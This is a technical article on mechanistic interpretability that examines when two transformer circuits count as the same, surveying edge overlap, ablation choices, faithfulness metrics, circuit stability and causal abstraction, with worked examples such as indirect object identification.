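# Circuit Equivalence in Neural Networks: When Two Inputs or Two Models Run the Same Computation

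## Circuits as subgraphs, and what "the same" could mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internals of a trained neural network to try to recover the algorithm that produces its outputs. Because networks are big, they usually pick one behaviour and look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour with everything else switched off. They have published circuits for filling in the right name in a sentence, continuing a repeated passage, naming a year later than a given one, and many other narrow skills.

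Circuit equivalence is the question of when two such circuits count as the same. It comes up within one model, for example when a researcher extracts one circuit from short sums and another from long sums and wants to know whether the model adds in one way or two. It also comes up when comparing models that solve the same task. Researchers have proposed four kinds of criteria: the circuits have the same edges, their parts play the same causal roles, they belong to the same set of implementations of some algorithm, or their weights compute the same function. All four depend on a precise definition of a circuit, which involves more choices than circuit diagrams suggest.

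### From transformer to graph

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for coming next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The work in between happens in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later component reads from that total. For layer $i$,

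$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads have added their share. (The formula leaves out biases and layer normalisation, as is the custom.)

Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can split it into its terms. The input to a head in layer 9 is the embedded input plus the output of every head and MLP in layers 0 to 8, and each of those terms can count as a separate connection. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$ wherever a component computes $f(a+b)$. This gives a directed graph without cycles, the *computational graph* $G=(V,E)$, whose nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, an input and an output. Many of its edges join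 non-adjacent layers, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the model does not compute these connections separately when it runs.

The usual graph of GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 32,491 edges. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. If the layers are numbered from 0, layer $l$ has $1+13l$ nodes before it (the input, plus 13 for each earlier layer). A head uses the stream three times, to form a query, a key and a value, so it has three incoming edges from each earlier node. The heads of layer $l$ therefore have $36(1+13l)$ incoming edges in total. The layer's MLP has $13+13l$, because it also reads the heads of its own layer. The total is the sum of these edges over all 12 layers, plus 157 edges into the output.

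Other analyses divide the network differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) splits each head into four nodes (key, query, value and output), which gives over 79,000 edges for gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion parameters. A node can also be a single neuron or a feature, meaning a direction in the internal state that represents one property of the input. Networks tend to pack several features into each neuron, which makes it harder to choose a unit.

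A circuit is a subset of the edges that connects the input to the output and that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Sun writes it as a function $c: E \to \{0,1\}$, where 1 means an edge is included and 0 means it is not. The definition does not guarantee that the subset is small, unique, or easy to find. GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates, and finding a minimal adequate one is intractable, so practical discovery methods approximate.

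### The indirect object task

Indirect object identification (IOI) appears as a task in nearly every paper on the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it this name in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how a model finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A short algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. On over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

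Wang and colleagues worked back from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Roughly, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and Name Mover Heads copy the other name into the prediction. Run alone, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues counted edges rather than heads, and put the IOI circuit at 1,041 edges.

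### Ablation

To run a circuit alone, we have to choose values for the edges it leaves out, because each node in the circuit still needs a value along every incoming edge. The list of edges in the circuit doesn't specify these values. To *ablate* an edge is to replace the value it carries with a stand-in.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with 0. Wang and colleagues found this noisy in practice. They suspected this was because 0 is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set. Their set used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar but not the information about which name appeared twice. Resample ablation uses the output from a run on a different input $x'$, usually a near copy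 of $x$ with the crucial detail changed. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, citing an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both push a network into states far from any it could actually reach.

Resampling lets a circuit omit any edge that carries the same value on $x$ and $x'$ without affecting the output, which matters a good deal when comparing circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the example of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", with 1901 replacing 1973 in the altered run. Any component that registers only that a year is due behaves the same way in both runs, so it drops out. The remaining circuit explains the difference between the two prompts, but not all of the behaviour on either. Zero ablation removes these constant values too. A circuit that still performs the task with every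 other edge set to zero is called a *standalone circuit*, or in some papers a sheaf, and circuits found by resampling usually fail that test.

The choice of stand-in can determine whether a method finds the right circuit. Conmy and colleagues' discovery algorithm, ACDC, works backward from the output to the input and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. They tested it on two tiny transformers that the tracr compiler had built to run known algorithms, so they could check its results against the correct circuits. ACDC did poorly with resample ablation but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation, at any threshold above zero.

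### Four measures of a circuit

Write $p_G(t\mid x)$ for the probability that the full model gives to next token $t$ on input $x$, and $p_C(t\mid x,x')$ for the circuit's probability when $x'$ supplies the stand-in values. *Faithfulness* is the average gap between the two, most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(G\,\|\,C)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\sum_t p_G(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_G(t\mid x)}{p_C(t\mid x,x')}\Big].$$

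The KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions is 0 when they agree everywhere, so a low score means a faithful circuit. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 scores about 0.04, and one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 scores 1.76.

*Sufficiency* is the claim that this gap is small enough, $D(G\,\|\,C)\le\varepsilon$. Nobody has a principled value for $\varepsilon$, so Shi and colleagues offer a relative version: the circuit should be more faithful than some chosen share $q$ of random circuits $C^r$,

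$$\Pr_{C^r}\big[D(G\,\|\,C)<D(G\,\|\,C^r)\big]\ge q.$$

Testing *necessity* reverses the experiment by ablating the circuit, keeping everything else, and measuring the damage, $D(G\setminus C\,\|\,G)$. Here a large value is evidence that the circuit is necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity and calls it completeness.

*Minimality* asks that no edge be idle. With $s$ for the score on the task, $y$ for the right answer and $C_{-e}$ for the circuit without edge $e$, the quantity

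$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big|\,s(C(x),y)-s(C_{-e}(x),y)\,\big|$$

should be clearly above zero for every edge in $C$.

A circuit can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder IOI circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that act against the right answer. Its logit difference was closer to the full model's (a gap of 0.1, against 0.46 for the more careful circuit), but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete. Their test for completeness was stricter than necessity. With $F$ for the average logit difference, they required $|F(C\setminus K)-F(G\setminus K)|$ to stay small for *every* subset $K$ of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. Checking every subset is infeasible, but a greedy search found some for which even the careful circuit differed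 from the model by 3.09, which is close to the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

Failing to distinguish sufficiency from necessity is also the most common way that published claims go too far. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the usual error, in which an experiment shows that intervening on some components changes the behaviour and researchers then call those components *the* mechanism, although other pathways might have produced it equally well.

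Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests and ran them on six published circuits. In the strict versions, the circuit must outperform the model as often as the model outperforms it, and the performance of what remains after ablating the circuit must be statistically independent of the model's. Two circuits hard-coded into the network passed all three strict tests. The circuit for continuing repeated text passed two, the one for completing Python documentation passed one, and the IOI and year-comparison circuits passed none. A circuit that consistently performs slightly worse than the model will fail the first of these tests, so the result does not make the IOI circuit worthless, and Shi and colleagues found the discovered circuits far from random. But it does mean that the IOI circuit is an approximation, and that comparing two circuits usually means comparing two approximations.

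### Two inputs, or two models

Two circuits from the same model are subsets of the same edge set $E$, so researchers can match their edges by name and compute an overlap score. For example, the edge from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) to the query of head 9.9 exists for every prompt, so they can check whether each circuit includes it. In graphs like Wang and colleagues', where a node is a head *at a token position*, they first need to match positions by grammatical role, because the fifth word may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another.

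Two models do not share one $E$, so a circuit $C\subseteq E_A$ and a circuit $C'\subseteq E_B$ are subsets of different sets. Their overlap is undefined without a map from the parts of one model to the parts of the other. Identical architecture does not determine this map. The layer formula above sums the heads' contributions, so exchanging two heads in a layer, along with their weights, swaps the labels but leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 12 heads has 479,001,600 such orderings. "Head 9.9" in one training run therefore has no special tie to "head 9.9" in another, and any conclusion about two models depends partly on the map.

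### The same function, or the same algorithm

We can sort circuits into kinds only if "the same" is an *equivalence relation*. Every circuit must be the same as itself (reflexivity). If $A$ is the same as $B$, then $B$ must be the same as $A$ (symmetry). If $A$ is the same as $B$ and $B$ is the same as $C$, then $A$ must be the same as $C$ (transitivity). Transitivity is the easiest of these to violate, because any tolerance can break it. For example, if two circuits count as the same when their probabilities for "Mary" differ by at most 0.05, a circuit at 0.80 matches one at 0.84, which matches one at 0.88, but the circuits at 0.80 and 0.88 do not match.

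Two networks compute the same function if they give the same outputs on all inputs. This equivalence relation is too coarse for interpretability, which aims to explain *how* a network gets its answer. Computer scientists faced the same problem with programs long before anyone studied circuits in transformers. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* places the candidate relations between two extremes. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm, including quicksort and mergesort.

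Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no equivalence relation on programs captures the intuitive idea of "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The textbook version divides and takes remainders, while Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Given 21 and 6, the textbook version takes the remainder, 3, and stops because 3 divides 6. The subtracting version reduces 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, and then reduces 6 to 3. The two versions have different intermediate states and running times, and a child who has not learned division can run only the subtracting one. Most mathematicians still call both "the Euclidean algorithm".

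Blass and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to taste but mostly to purpose. Suppose one program feeds its output to another. One can store the intermediate result, which is fast but needs memory, or recompute each character of it on demand, which is slow but needs almost none. Someone short of memory would consider these different algorithms, while someone with memory and time to spare would consider the difference an implementation detail. Even for a fixed purpose, being the same algorithm is not a transitive relation. One can sort a pile of exam papers by splitting it into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. With stacks of one paper this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. A slight change in stack size never seems to change the algorithm, yet enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

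This argument is about the intuitive notion, so it still allows exact relations defined for a stated purpose. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines one for simple programs on bit strings. Equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps, but some programs that match in both respects still count as different algorithms. The paper presents the relation only as a reasonable approximation. A definition of circuit equivalence can hardly aim for more than that, and it should state its purpose.

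### An example: two paths and an OR

Wang and colleagues use a small imaginary model to show how a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A smaller version of it illustrates most of the difficulties. The input $x$ is 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy it, $h_1=x$ and $h_2=x$, and the output is $h_1$ OR $h_2$, so the model returns $x$. The graph's four edges form two paths, $C_1 = \{x\to h_1,\ h_1\to \text{out}\}$ and $C_2=\{x\to h_2,\ h_2\to\text{out}\}$.

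On $x=1$ the model outputs 1. Under zero ablation, if we keep only $C_1$, the output unit computes 1 OR 0, which is 1, and keeping only $C_2$ gives the same result. With neither path, it computes 0 OR 0, which gives the wrong answer. So $x=1$ needs one path, and either will do. On $x=0$ the correct output is 0, and no edges are needed because the stand-in value happens to be the correct one, so the empty circuit already outputs 0.

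Now suppose we replace a removed path's value with its value on the opposite input. When $x=1$, the replacement value is 0 and the output doesn't change. When $x=0$, the replacement value is 1, so if we keep only $C_1$, the output unit computes 0 OR 1 and incorrectly returns 1. The output is therefore correct on both inputs only if we keep both paths.

Mean ablation replaces a value with ½, the average of 0 and 1, but OR is not defined at ½. We therefore have the output unit fire when $h_1+h_2\ge ¾$, which agrees with OR on zeros and ones. With no edges in the circuit, the sum is 1 and the unit fires. This is correct for $x=1$, but the circuit for $x=0$ now needs one path to bring the sum down to ½.

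| Stand-in value | Edges needed at $x=1$ | Edges needed at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | either path | none |
| Opposite input | either path | both paths |
| Mean (threshold ¾) | none | either path |

The weights are the same throughout the table. Someone who extracted a circuit for each input and compared their edges would find two different circuits, and how they differed would depend on the stand-in.

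An OR outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 0, so it works as an AND when 0 is the answer to preserve. This explains the second row. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the two gates. Corrupting one input of an OR in an otherwise clean run (*noising*) has no effect, because the other input keeps the output at 1, whereas restoring either input in an otherwise corrupted run (*denoising*) has an effect. For an AND, noising either input has an effect, but denoising only one does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the test of necessity and denoising as the test of sufficiency. Most discovery methods use noising, so they are prone to miss part of every OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues work out that the smallest faithful circuit needs every edge into an AND but only one edge, any one, into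 each OR. In their idealised setting, a model with ten separate two-input ORs would have 1,024 equally good smallest circuits.

Under zero ablation, $C_1$ is faithful on both inputs. It is also minimal, since removing either edge makes it unfaithful on $x=1$. It is not necessary, because $C_2$ is sufficient without it. The full graph is faithful and necessary, but $\delta$ is 0 for each of its four edges, so every edge is redundant by Shi and colleagues' measure. Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality allows the analyst to remove another set of parts first. Once $C_2$ is removed, the edges of $C_1$ affect the output, so the full graph is minimal under their definition.

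The two single paths, $C_1$ and $C_2$, compute the same function under zero ablation but share no edges. Whether they are the same circuit depends on how the answer will be used. Either path is enough to predict the output, but disabling the behaviour requires cutting both, so a report that treated them as one circuit would mislead someone trying to disable it. If the paths had come from two separate models, sending $h_1$ to $h_2$ would map $C_1$ exactly onto $C_2$, and the pair would count as a perfect match instead of having zero overlap.

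## Same edges: comparing circuits by structure

The simplest criterion is that two circuits are the same if they have the same edges. By this standard, the two paths through the OR are different circuits, and a model handles two prompts the same way if both need the same edges.

Much of the appeal is that this is cheap to check. Ablating every edge of GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 runs per input, but *edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ on the normal input and $z'_u$ its output on the altered one. The estimated effect on a loss $L$ of ablating the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

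$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

which is the change in what the edge carries, multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to $v$'s input. That sensitivity can be near zero at one point even when a large change would matter, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average it over several points between the two inputs. They call this version EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), and five points are enough in practice. Once an analyst has the top-scoring edges for two tasks, the rest is counting.

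The analyst also doesn't need to know what any edge does, so the method works even for behaviours whose algorithm is unknown. Because the result is a list of places in the network, someone who wants to disable two behaviours at once can start with the edges the two behaviours share. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on correcting individual facts in a model, suggests storing the circuits for some facts and reusing them as a starting point for others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls overlap between tasks "established evidence of shared computation", which is a stronger claim than counting shared edges can support on its own.

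### From identical edges to partial overlap

The strictest version requires identical edge sets. This is an equivalence relation, but circuits extracted from real models almost never satisfy it.

For two different models, the strict version is *graph isomorphism*. Circuits $C$ and $C'$ are isomorphic if some one-to-one map $\varphi$ between their nodes preserves the edges, so that $u\to v$ is in $C$ exactly when $\varphi(u)\to\varphi(v)$ is in $C'$. Circuits that differ only in how their heads are labeled therefore count as the same. But circuits that do different things can also count as the same, because a chain of two heads from input to output has the same shape whether the heads copy names or compare years. Adding the weights makes the test far too strict. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) shows that the graphs of two transformers, weights included, are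 isomorphic only if one model's weight matrices are the other's with rows and columns permuted, which we shouldn't expect of two models trained separately.

Most researchers therefore measure partial overlap, usually with the *Jaccard overlap*

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Researchers also compute overlap on nodes, which is more lenient because two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently. In two of the models in *Judge Circuits*, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the circuits for different rating tasks overlapped less in their edges but still used largely the same components.

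Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 50 edges lies wholly inside one of 500, the overlap is only 0.1. *Directed containment*, $|A\cap B|/|B|$, is the share of $B$'s edges that are also in $A$. In this example, it is 1 when $B$ is the smaller circuit and 0.1 when $B$ is the larger. These two values are more informative than the Jaccard overlap, but directed containment isn't symmetric, so it can't define "the same" by itself.

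*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models without mapping the parts of one to the parts of another. Within each model, it computes the Jaccard overlap between the neurons most important to each task, for every pair of tasks. It then computes the rank correlation between the resulting tables of overlaps, one per model. A high correlation would mean that two models divide up the tasks similarly, though their circuits for any one task could still be quite different.

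### Overlap by chance

Suppose we choose two circuits at random, so that each edge is in the first with probability $p$ and, independently, in the second with probability $q$. An edge is in both with probability $pq$ and in at least one with probability $p+q-pq$. The expected overlap is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[J]=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove this for ecologists who compare which species live on which islands. They recommend subtracting it from the observed value. When both circuits have the same density it simplifies to $p/(2-p)$:

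| Share of the graph in each circuit | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 40% | 0.25 |

Two random circuits the size of Conmy and colleagues' IOI circuit (1,041 edges) would have an edge overlap of about 0.016. The chance level matters most for node overlaps, because even a sparse set of edges can touch a large share of the nodes. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least 0.25 between every pair of tasks they studied in GPT-2 small, which is less than it seems given the last row of the table.

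Even circuits for tasks with little in common can overlap more than chance predicts. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, where chance overlap is at most about 0.01, and still found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between such tasks. Some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, are crucial to many tasks. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is therefore a better baseline than chance.

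Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the overlap between different tasks' circuits, using six tasks and five models. For each input they took the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLP layers, then kept the components that appeared for at least half of a task's inputs. Such a circuit can contain at most 20% of the components, so chance overlap is at most 0.11. The average overlap between two different tasks was 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The shared components were mostly whole MLP layers, each of which performs many functions.

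When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons as nodes, circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks. However, circuits for different inputs to the same task also had little in common. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's inputs made up a median of 3.9% of each input's circuit, compared with 88.6% when the nodes were attention heads and MLP layers. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline and the type of node used. Overlap also depends on the extraction method, since circuits that EAP-IG and a second method found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23.

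### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give the best example of a useful structural comparison in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which a prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and traced the important heads for each task backwards from the output.

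The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, a Jaccard overlap of 78%, compared with about 4% expected by chance. In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy a word into the prediction. The middle heads differ. IOI uses three inhibition heads, as in GPT-2 small, and a fourth head that directly lowers the repeated name's logit. Colored Objects instead uses three heads that direct the copying heads towards the object in question.

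For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit for naming a later year and found that 3 of its 18 components (16.7%) were also in the IOI circuit and 4 (22.2%) were also in the Colored Objects circuit. The percentages they report are containments. The corresponding Jaccard overlaps are about 0.07 and 0.10, which are even further below 0.78.

GPT-2 medium gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right, usually because it picks another colour from the list. The four IOI heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit are also active on this task, but three of them, the inhibition heads, spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

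This repair is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to copying heads works in both tasks, but it isn't usable because the researchers had to tell the heads which colours were wrong. They knew what to do with the four heads because they had already worked out each head's role in IOI, and the overlap alone would not have led them to the repair.

### Soft circuits and circuit stability

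All these comparisons depend on a cutoff, such as the top 2% of heads or the top 10% of components. Sun avoids the cutoff by keeping a score for every edge. A task is a probability distribution $D$ over inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. The model's *soft circuit* for the task is the function

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model $M$ with edge $e$ ablated and $L$ measures performance. Dividing the possible inputs and outputs into cells splits the task into subtasks, and each subtask $s$ has its own soft circuit $c_s$.

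To compare two soft circuits we need a similarity measure $K$. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all edges by score in each circuit and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Two soft circuits are *α-equivalent* if $K(c_s,c_{s'})\ge\alpha$. A model is *ε-circuit stable* on a task, for a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of ways to divide it, if

$$\inf_{S\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big]>\varepsilon.$$

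For every way of dividing the task into subtasks, the average similarity between two subtasks must be above $\varepsilon$. The pairs are drawn according to how often each subtask occurs, so rare subtasks have little effect on the average.

Sun's main experiment had gemma-2-2b add two numbers, each with one to eight digits. Sun used EAP-IG to estimate a soft circuit for each of the 64 subtasks, from (1,1) to (8,8). At $\alpha=0.4$ all 64 formed one family. At 0.6 there were roughly five families: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79, and as $\alpha$ approached 1 every subtask was in its own family.

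Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a model that had fully learned this could treat the subtasks (7,3) and (3,7) alike, but their circuits fell into different families. Sun then tested accuracy on 1,000 sums per subtask and found that the model did better when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20%.

The families line up with accuracy even though Sun grouped the circuits using only their edge scores. However, order separates the circuits only when the lengths differ by more than one, since the family whose lengths differ by one contains both (5,4) and (4,5). Sun describes a causal link as possible but doesn't test for one, which would require making the circuits more alike and then measuring accuracy. Both patterns could also appear even if the model uses the same method throughout, because edge scores depend on how much ablation changes the model's predictions,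 and these changes may look different when the model is unsure of the answer. Sun also fits an exponential curve to accuracy within two of the families, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but the curve has three free parameters and at most eight points to fit.

A second experiment, on true-or-false expressions, makes stability harder to use as a predictor. Sun gave the model phi-1.5 expressions containing only "not", where adding parentheses doesn't change the answer. The circuits with and without parentheses differed significantly, and adding parentheses reduced accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also included "and", so that parentheses could change the answer, the circuits again differed but accuracy held up. Sun argues that a good model *should* change circuits when parentheses matter. That seems right, but it means we have to know something about the task already to tell whether a difference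 between circuits is a good sign or a bad one.

Ranking every edge is also a problem because most of gemma-2-2b's edges hardly affect addition, yet each counts as much towards the rank correlation as an important one. If 1% of edges matter, two circuits with the same important edges but unrelated orders for the other 99% have a correlation of about 0.03. Two circuits that share no important edges but otherwise agree on the order have a correlation of about 0.96. Hanna and colleagues found a similar problem with a related rank correlation. EAP ranked the full set of edges more like true ablation did, but EAP-IG agreed better with ablation on the top few dozen and often gave more faithful circuits. Sun did look at the top 200 edges of some subtasks and found that members of a family shared many of them, so the families are probably not just an artefact of unimportant edges.

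### Similar to similar is not always similar

Despite its name, α-equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because matching by a threshold can break transitivity. For example, three circuits might have edges $A=\{1,2,3\}$, $B=\{2,3,4\}$ and $C=\{3,4,5\}$, with two circuits counted as the same if their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.5. $A$ and $B$ share two of four edges, an overlap of 0.5, and so do $B$ and $C$. But $A$ and $C$ share one of five, an overlap of 0.2, so they don't match. Mathematicians call a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive a *tolerance relation*.

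Rank correlation has the same problem. If $A$ and $B$ correlate at $\alpha$, and so do $B$ and $C$, then $A$ and $C$ are only guaranteed to correlate at $2\alpha^2-1$ or more. For $\alpha=0.6$, this lower bound is −0.28. To guarantee a correlation of 0.6 between $A$ and $C$, the other two correlations would have to be about 0.89.

A common fix is to draw a line between every pair of circuits that passes the threshold and treat each *connected component*, meaning all the circuits reachable from one another along the lines, as one family. The published version of Sun counts families this way. This gives a true equivalence relation, but two circuits in the same family can have no edge in common, as happens when adding $\{4,5,6\}$ to the example extends the chain.

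This affects Sun's two main results differently. The single family at 0.4 shows only that a chain of similar circuits links any two subtasks, so Sun's conclusion that no two subtasks rely on entirely separate components doesn't follow. The separate families at 0.6 are better supported, because the similarity between two circuits in different families must fall below the threshold. We could instead require every pair within a family to meet the threshold, but then the families are no longer unique, because $B$ could go with $A$ or with $C$.

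### Overlap against faithfulness

If two tasks use the same mechanism, the circuit for one should also work on the other. Hanna and colleagues tested this with nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance and ran it on every other task. They scored faithfulness as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, which equals 1 when the circuit's performance matches the full model's. Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on normal and altered inputs.

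Overlap predicted the results fairly well. Its correlation with faithfulness across tasks was 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of this comes from the easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. Overlap predicted little in the middle of the range, where a researcher would want help. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit scored 0.2 on categories. Two variants of the year-comparison task had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each one's circuit worked well on the other's task.

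Jaccard overlap is symmetric, so a pair of circuits gets the same score whichever one comes first. Hanna and colleagues tried containment instead, which reflected the category circuit's large size but also overestimated the similarity of other pairs. Their explanation is that it matters *which* edges two circuits share. One EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit but had 0% faithfulness. They suggest a distance measure that weights each edge by its importance.

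Newer work has found the same gap in a larger model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for two versions of an entity-tracking task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top 5% of edges had an overlap of 0.46, about 18 times chance. On the second version of the task, its own circuit was 93% faithful, but the first version's circuit was only 39% faithful. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports overlap and cross-task faithfulness side by side, which seems sensible.

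Faithfulness across tasks is also a flawed test, because larger circuits pass it more easily. The full model is perfectly faithful on every task, but that doesn't show that it performs them all in the same way.

Low overlap can also mislead, and one behaviour may have several circuits that share few edges. In GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues found no overlap between the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten for Colored Objects. Yet four of the IOI heads copied words in both tasks, and a fifth lowered the logit of whatever it attended to in both. Sun accepts that soft circuits miss such similarities and defends this on grounds of simplicity, because a model that stores the same procedure twice has a longer description, which theory associates with weaker generalisation guarantees. That may be a good reason to prefer a model without duplicates, but the duplicates still run the same algorithm.

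## Same causal roles: circuits that realise one higher-level algorithm

To count duplicate circuits as the same, we have to compare what their parts do instead of which edges they use. On this view, two circuits are the same when one higher-level algorithm correctly predicts how both behave, including when a researcher changes an intermediate value. These interventions matter because two correct algorithms for a task give the same outputs on every normal run, and their outputs differ only when something disturbs an intermediate step.

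### Causal models and alignment maps

An algorithm and a network are different kinds of object, so we need a common way to describe them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses *deterministic causal models*. In such a model $M$, each variable $X$ has a mechanism $F_X$, a function that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are neurons or heads, and the mechanisms come from the weights. In an algorithm, the variables are intermediate results, and the mechanisms are the steps that produce them. An *intervention* $i$ fixes some variables at chosen values, overriding their mechanisms. We write $M_i$ for the model after the intervention and $\text{Solve}(M_i)$ for the values all its variables then take.

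An *alignment map* connects the low-level model $L$ (the network) to the high-level model $H$ (the algorithm). It gives each variable $X$ of $H$ its own group of neurons $\Pi_X$, with no neuron in two groups, and a function $\pi_X$ that turns the group's activations into a value of $X$. It ignores any neurons left over. Together, the functions $\pi_X$ translate a full state of the network into a full state of the algorithm. Call this translation $\tau$, and let $\omega$ be the matching translation of interventions. $H$ is an *exact abstraction* of $L$ if

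$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i))=\text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. In words, changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

The equation comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which used it to test whether two probabilistic models could describe the same system. According to *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), Beckers and Halpern objected that a convenient choice of probabilities could hide a mismatch between the models. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), they defined several other relations and judged *constructive abstraction*, which uses separate groups of variables, the cleanest. They also conjectured that a looser relation, strong abstraction, takes this grouped form under a few technical conditions,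 but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples. The 2017 paper gave no rule for choosing among a model's exact transformations, a gap that matters a great deal for circuits.

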